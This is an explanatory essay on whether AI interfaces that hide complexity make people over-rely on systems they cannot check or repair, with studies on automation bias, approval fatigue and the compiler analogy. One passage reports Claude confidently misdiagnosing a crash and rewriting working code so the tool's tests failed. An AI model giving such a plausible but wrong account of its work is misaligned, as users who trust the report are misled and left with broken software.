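# Do AI interfaces that hide complexity make people dependent on systems they cannot check or maintain?

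## What is an AI interface that hides complexity, and what is the fear about it?

An AI interface is an AI system that lets a person read or change software and data without handling them directly. The person types a request in ordinary language. A language model, which is a program trained on text, then finds the files, writes and runs the commands, and reports the outcome in plain words. The underlying system is the code, databases, files and services that the model works on. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out many such steps on the person's behalf, such as editing files or running code.

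Large companies already use such interfaces. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber's tool for asking questions about company data handles more than 1.2 million queries a month. The fear is that people who use their systems only by asking an AI will lose the ability to check its answers, notice when the underlying system has changed or broken, and repair it themselves.

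### From question to answer

A finance officer at a hypothetical charity has to tell the trustees how much staff travel cost last year. Staff expense claims are in one table of the ledger and payments on the charity's bank cards are in another, and a branch that joined later records its train tickets under "field costs". She asks an AI assistant for the total, and a few seconds later it answers £31,000.

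*Beyond Document Retrieval (2026)*, a design study of agents for company databases, describes what happens in those seconds. The language model turns the question into a query, an instruction in a formal language, usually SQL. The database runs the query and returns raw results, and the model summarizes those in a sentence. The model doesn't have to read through the whole ledger, as a bookkeeper might.

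Choosing which table to query can be harder than writing the query. In Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, an employee complains about having many similar tables, some of which include logged-out users while others don't. The company has 70,000 datasets. Its agent chooses among them using past queries, descriptions by in-house experts, the code that produces each table, internal documents and a memory of earlier corrections. It then writes the SQL, runs it, and tries again if the result looks wrong, for instance because it has no rows. The agent also fills gaps in the question. If someone asks about business growth without giving dates and ignores the request to clarify, it may assume the last seven or thirty days.

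Each of those choices can change the number. Xu and colleagues show a query of more than 180 lines and warn that common slips in such code "can silently invalidate results". For example, a join that matches one payment to several rows can count the same money more than once. Their agent does list its assumptions and steps beside each answer, with links to the underlying results. So an interface can hide complexity by default and still let users inspect it, though they can do their daily work without looking.

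Ma and colleagues tried to measure how often such answers are right. They interviewed six companies about what makes real data difficult, then built 104 questions with the same difficulties: records spread over several databases, one item under different identifiers, figures buried in free text, and terms that only an insider would know. The best of three agents got 57% of attempts right. The researchers had deliberately corrupted the data, and stronger models have come out since, so this result is a poor guide to error rates at the end of 2026. In 90% of the wrong answers, the agent's mistake was in planning or coding the analysis, not in choosing the data, so the charity's assistant could name the right tables and still add them up wrongly.

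### Checking, noticing and repairing

Suppose the £31,000 covers expense claims only, and the cards add another £17,000. The trustees expected about £30,000 and no error message appears, so the figure goes into the annual accounts. This is over-reliance, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. Over-reliance in this sense is an action, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. Dependence builds up over time and does not require an error. A finance officer who accepts a correct figure every month has not over-relied on the assistant, but she may be unable to do without it.

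If she had the card statements on her desk and still went with £31,000, the fault would be automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act uses the term more broadly, for a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

Suppose the first answer was right. In June the firm that supplies the accounting software splits the category "travel" into "travel" and "accommodation". In July the officer asks her usual question and gets a lower figure because it no longer includes accommodation, so spending seems to have fallen. Anything her answer depends on that someone else controls is upstream of it, including the accounting software and the language model. A silent change is an upstream change that alters results without notice to the people who rely on them. Silent corruption is damage to data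 or documents that triggers no error message, as when an agent tidying the ledger overwrites some of the payment dates.

OpenAI's own data had a fault of this sort. Recorded use of one ChatGPT feature dipped in December 2025 because a logging problem that began on 13 November had left real use uncounted. The agent gave that explanation, which is a point in its favour, but only after an employee noticed the dip and asked about it.

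The ability to repair the system is lost more slowly. The officer discovers the missing card payments and asks the assistant to include them, so it writes a rule. That rule counts some hotel bills twice, so the assistant writes another. A year later there are forty rules, and nobody at the charity can say which ones still matter. The ledger has lost maintainability, which is how easily someone other than a system's author can correct, change and extend it. When the assistant goes down in the week of the audit, the officer has no fallback, meaning no way to keep working by hand or with another tool.

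A person can have one of these abilities without the others. The officer can check the annual total against the bank statements without understanding any of the forty rules. A programmer who knows every rule may still be unable to confirm one travel figure, because it depends on whether a certain hotel bill was for a work trip and nobody kept the receipt. Noticing that the answers have changed requires a record of earlier answers or a test that repeats an old question, because even a thorough check in January can't detect a change in July.

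Software teams face the same split. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, imagines an engineer who built the retry logic of a payment service and knows it better than anyone. Over six months, AI-generated changes rework it. She reviews and approves each one, and every test passes. When customers start seeing duplicate charges, she goes straight to the safeguard she designed against duplicates and finds it working as intended. One of the changes had moved the step that labels each payment, so every retry now looked like a new payment. Although she had reviewed every change and the failure was noticed, her understanding of the system was out of date, so she looked in the wrong place. Ginac predicts that teams that use AI heavily will take longer to diagnose failures but no longer to detect them. No one has run a study to test this.

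People can lack that picture for different reasons, and the remedies differ. Some never formed one because they handed the work to the AI from the start. Others, like the engineer, have one that no longer matches the system. Someone with a good, current picture may just not be paying attention. Ginac suggests testing for this by asking the person to verify. If performance recovers, the problem was attention. Another possible cause is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, which differs from never having had the ability.

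For a whole team, the shortfall is called cognitive debt, an accumulated loss of understanding of what the system does and why, whatever the quality of the code. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 blog posts, articles and other accounts by practitioners, treats the debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. A developer who does not know one part of the code is no problem if a colleague does. By that standard, the finance officer need not learn SQL, as long as she can reach someone who knows both SQL and the ledger. Technical debt, the older term, is in the code itself, where hasty changes make later ones harder.

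### The argument

The worry is older than today's chatbots. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) wrote that people run up a debt when they accept a machine's answers because they seem consistently right, without looking for a theory that explains them. A later version of the essay compares this with aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897 but which wasn't explained until 1995. Refusing to take it in the meantime would not have been sensible, and Zittrain thinks it is often worth accepting answers without a theory, certainly for something like a machine-made pizza recipe. The drawback is that people who have only the answers miss the early warning they would get from seeing a theory stop fitting.

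He also worries about what happens when systems interact. In 2011, two Amazon sellers used formulas to price the same used book about flies. One set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its own at 127.059% of the first. Each round of repricing raised the price by about 27%, and it eventually passed $1.7 million. Both formulas were simple and made sense alone, but nobody was checking how they interacted.

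Zittrain had in mind answers that even a system's builders could not explain, at least until someone worked out the theory behind them. The charity's case is milder because the query is written in a language people can read, and someone could go through it in an afternoon. The officer lacks the training to do that, or just a reason to take the time.

An undated opinion piece, Scientific American's *AI Is Becoming a Band-Aid over Bad, Broken Tech Industry Design Choices*, suggests a commercial motive for hiding complexity behind AI. A new iPhone comes with 38 apps, of which the owner can delete 27, and a settings menu that is not in alphabetical order. The piece argues that Apple has no need to tidy this up because it can offer an AI-powered search that finds things in the mess. Any error in that search then becomes "a single point of failure", and the company that runs the AI can steer what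 the user finds. This is a reasonable complaint about clutter but weak evidence about AI, because by the piece's own account the clutter built up over decades, and nothing in it shows that Apple would have cleaned up without AI.

*The New Complexity Trap*, an essay of March 2026, applies the idea to law: people reach the law only through an AI, adding to it gets easier, and its decay goes unnoticed. Florian Herrengt wrote a scene about software that Willison (2026) quoted in August. A team has asked an AI to fix the same bug four times. Someone asks the person who worked on the feature where its data comes from, and that person has to ask Claude. The two watch the text scroll by. "Neither of you has any idea whether any of it is true," Herrengt writes. The scene shows all the losses together, but it is a sketch and doesn't show how common such teams are.

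Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. People increasingly reach software and data through AI interfaces, and they stop opening the underlying systems.
2. An AI can work through disorder, so disorder costs its users less than it did. Adding to a system gets cheaper, tidying it brings less reward, and complexity grows.
3. People who never handle a system do not learn how it works, and those who once knew it fall out of date. Fewer of them can tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one.
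4. Upstream changes and damaged data can alter answers without an error message. Someone who sees only the answers has little to compare them with.
5. Sooner or later the AI makes a mistake that it cannot fix, or becomes unavailable. Repair then falls to people who do not understand the system and have no fallback.
6. So AI interfaces increase people's dependence on systems that they can neither check nor maintain.

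The argument can hold without premise 2, because even a ledger that never gets messier becomes opaque when the only person who understood it retires. Premise 3 restates an old concern about automation, which Ginac traces to Bainbridge's remark that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators.

The argument depends most on premise 5. If AI systems can reliably check and maintain what they build, it matters much less that the finance officer cannot. A more general reply is that hidden detail is normal in computing, and nobody reads the machine code under a spreadsheet. Ibrahim and colleagues accept a version of this for calculators. They say that losing speed at mental arithmetic is less of a worry because the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They doubt that language models meet those conditions.

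### An increase compared with what?

The conclusion is that these interfaces increase dependence, so it has to be tested against how dependent people were before AI. Most people could not check or maintain the systems they used then either.

Old code is the clearest example. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed 69 ageing federal computer systems and identified the 11 most in need of modernization, eight of which use outdated languages. Two Treasury systems run on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people can support. Banks have the same problem. Zittrain recounts that when the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch in 2012, millions of customers could not withdraw money or see their balances, and the bank needed days to find the cause and rebuild the corrupted data. Consultants such as Accenture have charged banks hundreds of millions of dollars to replace these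 systems.

Spreadsheets may be the closest match to the charity's ledger. Deloitte's *Health NZ Financial Management Review* (2024) found that New Zealand's public health service, which spent NZ$28 billion a year, ran its consolidated finances from a single Excel file. Staff had often typed in figures by hand, which made them hard to trace to a source. Some errors were noticed only in later months. When a district corrected an earlier month, the correction did not reach the main file. So checking, noticing and repair had all gone wrong with no AI involved. Deloitte listed the spreadsheet as only one of many causes of the organisation's loss of financial control, along with reorganisation and weak budgeting.

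Expert work on databases is also an imperfect standard. Ma and colleagues cite a review of two public test sets for query-writing that found error rates of 52.8% and 62.8% in the annotations meant to define a correct result.

Before the charity had the assistant, the finance officer would have asked its bookkeeper, or the contractor who installed the ledger, and trusted the answer. She may be better off with the assistant, because she can ask it for the query, or for a list of every payment behind the £31,000, at any hour and as often as she likes. A charity whose only bookkeeper has already retired gives up very little by using one. The worry is about a charity whose bookkeeper stops opening the ledger because the assistant is quicker.

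## Is an AI interface different from a compiler or any other layer that hides detail?

Programmers depend on compilers to translate their code into instructions for a processor, and almost nobody reads those instructions. If that does no harm, it is not obvious why a finance officer should have to read the query that produced her travel total.

Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, recalls that programmers at first read a compiler's output to see whether they liked it. As they came to trust it, they stopped looking, and few newcomers learned to write code at that level. Dash thinks the same may now happen to ordinary code. Teams would write specifications, give AI agents enough context and run tests, including some run by a named person accountable for the result, but they would not read the agents' code. Das (2025) points out that early compilers also produced slow or buggy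 code and drew the same complaints AI does now, but later improved.

### What a good layer hides

Hiding detail can make a system easier to repair. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a small program that rotates the words in lines of text and lists the results alphabetically. In the first, each step was a separate module, and all the modules worked directly on the lines in memory, so changing the storage format meant changing every module. In the second, only one module handled the storage format. The others called it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five, so a programmer could change the format by editing one module. Parnas called this information hiding.

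This is the opposite of what people worried about AI predict. But Parnas hid each decision behind an exactly specified interface. A request for the third character of a word, for example, has one right answer, and anybody can test whether the module returns it.

In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), Joel Spolsky argues that all non-trivial abstractions leak. An abstraction is a simplified picture of something complicated, and it leaks when the hidden detail starts to matter. SQL, for example, lets people state what data they want without saying how to fetch it, but one query can take thousands of times longer than another that means the same thing. Whoever fixes the slow query must learn what the database is doing. Spolsky concludes that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning", and that programmers who know only a code-generating tool get stuck when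 it leaks.

Most of Spolsky's leaks are easy to notice, and the slow query still returns the right rows. A worse leak affected a mail system, which failed to forward users' messages if the file server holding their forwarding instructions was down. An AI that misreads a question is more like the mail system than the slow query, because its answer arrives promptly and looks normal.

People can use a compiler without checking its output because they have other reasons to trust it. The language it translates has a written specification, and the same input gives the same output. An installed version doesn't change until its owner upgrades it. Developers test it in public, and experts can inspect and repair it. Pike (2025) says in *AI Won't Eat Compilers* that people expect an error rate well below one in a billion because compilers run so often. When Pike asked GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Deep Think to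 compile a trivial program, both said they couldn't and offered a script that would call an ordinary compiler.

### Two readings of one question

English has no written specification of this kind. Suppose the charity's assistant has put expense claims and card payments into one table, and the financial year runs from April to March. The officer asks how much staff travel cost last year. She could mean the money that the charity paid out during the year:

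```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM travel_costs
WHERE paid_on BETWEEN '2025-04-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

She could also mean the cost of the trips that staff took during the year:

```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM travel_costs
WHERE trip_date BETWEEN '2025-04-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

The first query gives £48,000. The second gives £44,500 because it leaves out £5,500 that the charity paid in April 2025 for trips in March, and adds £2,000 for trips in March 2026 that the charity paid for later. The queries differ by one column name, and both run without an error. The first total will match the bank statements, but the charity needs the second if its accounts record costs when they arise.

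The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned about this in the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Programming languages had improved, he wrote, so that many silly mistakes led to an error message instead of a wrong answer. He valued formal languages because a few simple rules exclude a great deal of nonsense, whereas in everyday language it is easy to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". The officer could still have picked the wrong date in SQL, but writing the query would have required picking one, and the query would have recorded the choice.

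Dijkstra also suspected that machines taking instructions in Dutch or English would be as hard to make as to use. He overestimated how hard they would be to make. In *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, Haldar thinks he would have been wrong about using them too.

Better models make fewer bad guesses, but somebody still has to guess what a vague request means. Keles, a programmer who has written on the compiler comparison, imagines a model that never makes things up and always produces some reasonable program. A request for a note-taking app would still fit a huge number of programs, and the user might find out only later which choices the model had made. People wrote vague requests long before AI, and a bookkeeper could also have misread the officer's question, but Keles thinks it is new that a vague request turns so directly into running code. An assistant can help by asking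 the officer which date she means or by listing its assumptions, as OpenAI's data agent does, but then she has to be precise after all. A 2026 position paper, *Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages*, proves within its own mathematical framework that beyond some level of precision, spelling out requirements takes more effort in English than in a formal language.

The security firm Trail of Bits tried to show in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) that AI models can change a program's meaning even when the input is exact. An engineer asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python, and all three gave the obvious translation. The engineer counts this as a change of meaning because C does not define what happens when the result is too big to store, while Python produces a larger number. This is a weak example because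 the two functions agree wherever C defines a result, so the translation would only cause problems for someone who relied on how a particular compiler handles the undefined case.

### Why the same question can give different answers

A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, but most commercial services can still give different answers to the same prompt.

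The reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which its chips add numbers, so the scores differ in their last digits. If two tokens are nearly tied, the other one may be chosen, and the rest of the answer follows from it. Willison (2025) quotes the main finding of Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that the load on the server, and with it the batch size, keeps varying. The officer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

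In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found that one small model's top choice of token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%) when they ran it on a batch of 32 texts instead of one at a time. Nothing changed when they repeated the single runs. All 62 cases were near-ties. But an answer has many steps, and in a test on school maths problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere. A changed token matters more with an agent than in a chat, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, because it may be part of a database query or an instruction to a tool, and the agent bases its next steps on the result.

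Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the chips add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, down from 61.5% for an earlier version. Someone who runs their own model can therefore have repeatable output if they accept the slowdown. Customers of a hosted service may not have that choice. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default.

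Even if a model's output were repeatable, its answers could still change or be wrong. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the model's randomness does not stop a database row or a web page from changing. The officer may also word her question differently next time. And the assistant can repeat the same error, answering £48,000 every month when the accounts need £44,500.

Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, thinks the objection misses the point, because engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Ordinary computers contain caches and parallel threads whose timing nobody can predict. One of Spolsky's own examples, the internet protocol TCP, supports this. It checks what arrives and requests again whatever is missing, so it can deliver messages intact over a network that loses and scrambles them. But this works only because TCP has something to check against. Haldar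 says programmers often do too, since they can run the code and compare the result with what they intended. The officer has nothing to compare her total with until someone works it out another way.

### Finding and fixing faults

The other reasons to trust a compiler are that its versions are fixed, its tests are public, and experts can repair it. With a hosted model, the provider may decide when the version changes. Compilers also go wrong, so the tests and repairs need a closer look.

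Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, points out that all the major compilers have bugs and none has a proof of correctness. The testing tool Csmith found many faults in the parts of C compilers that speed code up, but none in the corresponding part of CompCert, which does have such a proof. Eline cares more that compiler developers can respond to a bug report by finding the faulty lines, correcting them and adding a test that fails if the bug returns. Nobody can reliably do this with a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

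Boiten, a professor of cyber security, adds that retraining a model to fix one error may introduce others elsewhere. A model that answers a question correctly in a test may still get it wrong another time. Boiten concludes that professionals should keep such systems out of any serious application, except in limited roles where something else reliably catches the errors. This general ban goes too far for an AI interface that shows its work. A database expert who wants to know why the total is £48,000 can read the query and find the reason, `paid_on`, without looking inside the model.

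Open source code alone does not make a compiler trustworthy either. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how he had altered a C compiler so that it added a secret password to the Unix login program whenever it compiled that program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the compiled version. Once he had compiled this version, he could delete both alterations from the source. Any compiler that people then built from the clean source with the altered compiler would still contain them.

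Russ Cox got the original code from Thompson and ran it for *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023). The code is 99 lines long, plus a short script. Thompson got one group to install the compiler, and they became suspicious because a bug made it slightly larger each time it compiled itself.

Cox describes a defence that programmers have since worked out. They compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file exactly matches the one it produces from that source. This works only if the same input always gives the same output, which programmers had to work to achieve because compilers tend to put details such as the time or a file name into their output.

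Cox thinks almost nobody checks whether the programs they install match their source code. But a few experts can check for everyone, because one comparison covers every copy of the same version. Nobody is likely to do the same for a single AI answer about one charity's travel costs.

### A saved program or a fresh answer

The compiler comparison fits some uses of AI much better than others. Suppose the charity has the assistant write the travel query once. The bookkeeper decides that it should group spending by trip date, checks the result against a year of receipts and saves the query. The database then runs it each month without a language model. The model might have written a different query on another day, but that no longer matters, just as it doesn't matter what another programmer would have written. If the officer types her question afresh every month, the assistant may group spending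 by payment date in May and by trip date in June, making spending seem to have changed when it has not.

Dash has saved programs in mind, and these still need testing. Trail of Bits describes a developer who ran the firm's plagiarism detector, saw it crash and asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function, rewrote it and submitted a long, confident explanation. The engineer who had written the function months earlier found the explanation plausible, and the crash had stopped. But the tool now produced no output, and its tests failed. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which a Mac treats as the same name by default. Because the old code still existed, the engineer could go back to it, reproduce the crash and find the cause within minutes.

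Some people propose storing only the prompts and having AI generate the code from them. Bowley objects in *Why AI won't work as a software development abstraction* that even without randomness and invented facts, complexity would pile up as requirements changed. Elon Musk went further than this proposal in 2026, predicting that by the end of the year AI would write machine code directly, with no source code in between (quoted in engrlog, *Why "Skip the Code, Ship the Binary" Is a Category Error*). When AI regenerates a program from its prompts, it has to redo every choice the prompts left open, and a program that exists only as machine code is very hard for a person to read.

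The charity could also save two tested queries, "travel paid" and "travel taken", and have the assistant pick between them. It might still pick the wrong one, but the officer would see the query's name next to the figure and could object without knowing SQL.

The amount of hidden detail is a poor guide to the risk, since a compiler hides at least as much as an AI interface does. It matters more whether someone has written down what the request means, whether the system will handle the same request the same way next month, and whether a person who finds a mistake can correct it permanently. A saved, tested query meets all three conditions. A new answer with its query attached at least shows which meaning the model chose this time. If the answer is only a figure, the officer can't see which meaning the model chose.

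## Do people check what the AI tells them?

Checking an answer takes time, and most answers are right, so it can make sense not to check. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of the check. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose the charity's assistant gets 2% of questions wrong, the finance officer's check catches half of the errors, and each uncaught error costs £1,000. A check is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × £1,000 = £10, so if it takes £15 of her time, she should skip it. After 500 unchecked questions, the records will contain about ten wrong figures, costing £10,000. Checking all 500 answers would have cost £7,500, saved £5,000 and still left about five errors. By Ibrahim and colleagues' definition, she has over-relied on the assistant ten times, although each decision to skip the check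 was reasonable.

Some checks are worth much more. If the officer saves a query and runs it every month for a year, one check covers twelve monthly figures and is worth £120. It also matters who bears the loss. If a £1,000 error would only embarrass the officer, she may skip a check that the charity would pay for.

She also has to guess p, the chance that the assistant is wrong. Suppose it is wrong 5% of the time, so a check is worth £25 and she should do it. If she thinks the rate is 1%, she will value the check at £5 and skip it. So a skipped check is evidence of over-reliance only if people misjudge these quantities or ignore evidence that takes almost no effort to look at.

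### How an AI interface changes the sum

With older tools, people did some checking as part of the work. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) points out that a spreadsheet's formulas show its assumptions, and that a search engine returns several sources to compare. A chatbot usually gives one finished answer. An officer who added up travel costs by hand would probably have come across the card payments. With the assistant, she has to go looking for them, which raises c.

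An AI can also make checking easier, for instance by explaining its answer, but people may then catch fewer errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested three aids for people judging whether an AI had extracted data correctly from a document: the full text, the relevant passages, and an explanation written by a language model. The explanations let people judge quickly, which lowered c in the formula, but they also led people to trust the AI too much and made them less likely to detect its errors, which lowered d.

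The interface can also affect how reliable users think an AI's answers are. Ghosh and colleagues argue that chatbots come across as authoritative, and that even a list of references can give the impression that the system has already checked its answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was removed.

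Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said always. One who never checked explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Checking only in those cases would have missed the charity's error, because the wrong total of £31,000 was close to what the trustees expected. Someone who checks one answer in fifty could also say they check "at least sometimes", so experiments that plant errors are better evidence of what people do.

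### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists were testing whether people check a computer's advice decades before chatbots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight using instruments that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid failed to announce (errors of omission) more often than students without it did. They also followed its wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

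Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), describes complacency as monitoring an automated system too little, which happens when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure complacency. Some of what looks like complacency may be sensible, because a busy person has little attention to spare and a reliable system rarely needs it. Following a wrong recommendation is harder to excuse when the evidence against it is already in front of the person.

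Radiologists can check a computer's opinion of an image because they see the image too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

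In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each checked the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), both with and without AI. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, and the correct response was to rate the scan unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
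|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. In the brain scan study it seemed to protect readers completely, but each figure there is based on only 30 ratings. In the mammogram study, even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. That study compared readers' accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions, so the drop combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from incorrect ones. Its suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is weak evidence of how often a real product would mislead anyone.

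### Following a language model's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran a similar test with a chatbot, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, so c is tiny.

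In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. People consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny.

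The 79.8% overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the tempting answer without it. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Access to the chatbot lowered that to 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a drop of about 14 percentage points, and raised it to 71.0% when it was set to be correct, a gain of about 25. If the chatbot was wrong half the time, people who had it still did slightly better on average (about 51%) than people who didn't. But they were also more confident (77%, against 65% for those working alone), and confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

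An AI's answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In another experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

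In both studies, the AI was wrong far more often than people had reason to expect. Someone whose assistant has been right 98 times in 100 can reasonably follow it on a question about a film. It would be more worrying if people failed to notice that an assistant was bad even after using it repeatedly.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust their trust in a model to how often it is right. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth measured how much participants had come to trust it. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one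 that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had not learned which model to believe.

Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. This is a problem for the finance officer, who gets much less feedback than a puzzle-solver. If her July total is wrong, she may not find out until the audit, if at all. After five hundred answers without a complaint, she may conclude that the assistant is reliable, even though errors could have gone unnoticed.

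### Checking a query or a data analysis

Solving puzzles and answering film trivia are different from querying a charity's ledger. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, studied database querying directly. They gave 12 questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Half wrote the queries by hand. The other half typed the questions into a commercial tool based on GPT-4o, which showed them the SQL it produced and let them edit it.

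The tool's users took 31% less time per question but got 46% of answers right, against 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With so few people, this 18-point gap could be due to chance (p-value 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the tool kept timing out. Because the tool was faster, both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 by hand. That is fine for someone who wants many rough answers, but much less so for someone who needs one figure for the annual accounts.

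These users could read the queries and spent much of their time checking them, but most of the wrong answers came back as plausible tables with no error message. When a user sounded pleased with a result, that was not a reliable sign that it was right. Ipeirotis and Zheng also gave everyone hints naming the columns to use, which an officer with a vague question about travel would not have.

She is more like the participants in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025). The ten people in its first survey worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. They judged eight AI-written analyses of a company's sales, using plain descriptions of the methods and results without seeing the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who found the most flaws could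 earn a $6 bonus on top of $8.

At least one person missed each flaw. In one task, the company wanted to know how much sales would rise if it chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Spotting this problem takes no knowledge of statistics, yet only five of the ten people did, which happens to match the d of 50% assumed for the officer. Most also missed that an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, something marketers know about. In a second survey with new answers, eight of nine people caught the single-price flaw when the explanation was divided into steps, but only four of nine did when each step also listed alternative methods. The samples are tiny, and the flawed answers came from Llama 3.1, a model well behind those of late 2026. Better models will make such mistakes less often, but that alone won't make people better at spotting the ones that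 remain.

### Approving an agent's actions by habit

An agent often asks for permission before it changes files or runs programs, so the user has to check its actions again and again. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to these requests.

Many of these requests are hardly worth reading because d in the formula is so low. For example, an agent may ask to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving this routine-looking command lets the agent run whatever code `setup.py` contains, which the request does not show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products consist of a raw command on a single line. Some products ask only whether to allow the action, without giving any context.

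A session can also involve hundreds of approval requests, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents mishandling files. At 20 seconds each, 300 requests would take an hour and 40 minutes to read. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. The study covers only cases where something went wrong, so it cannot show how risky automatic approval is in general.

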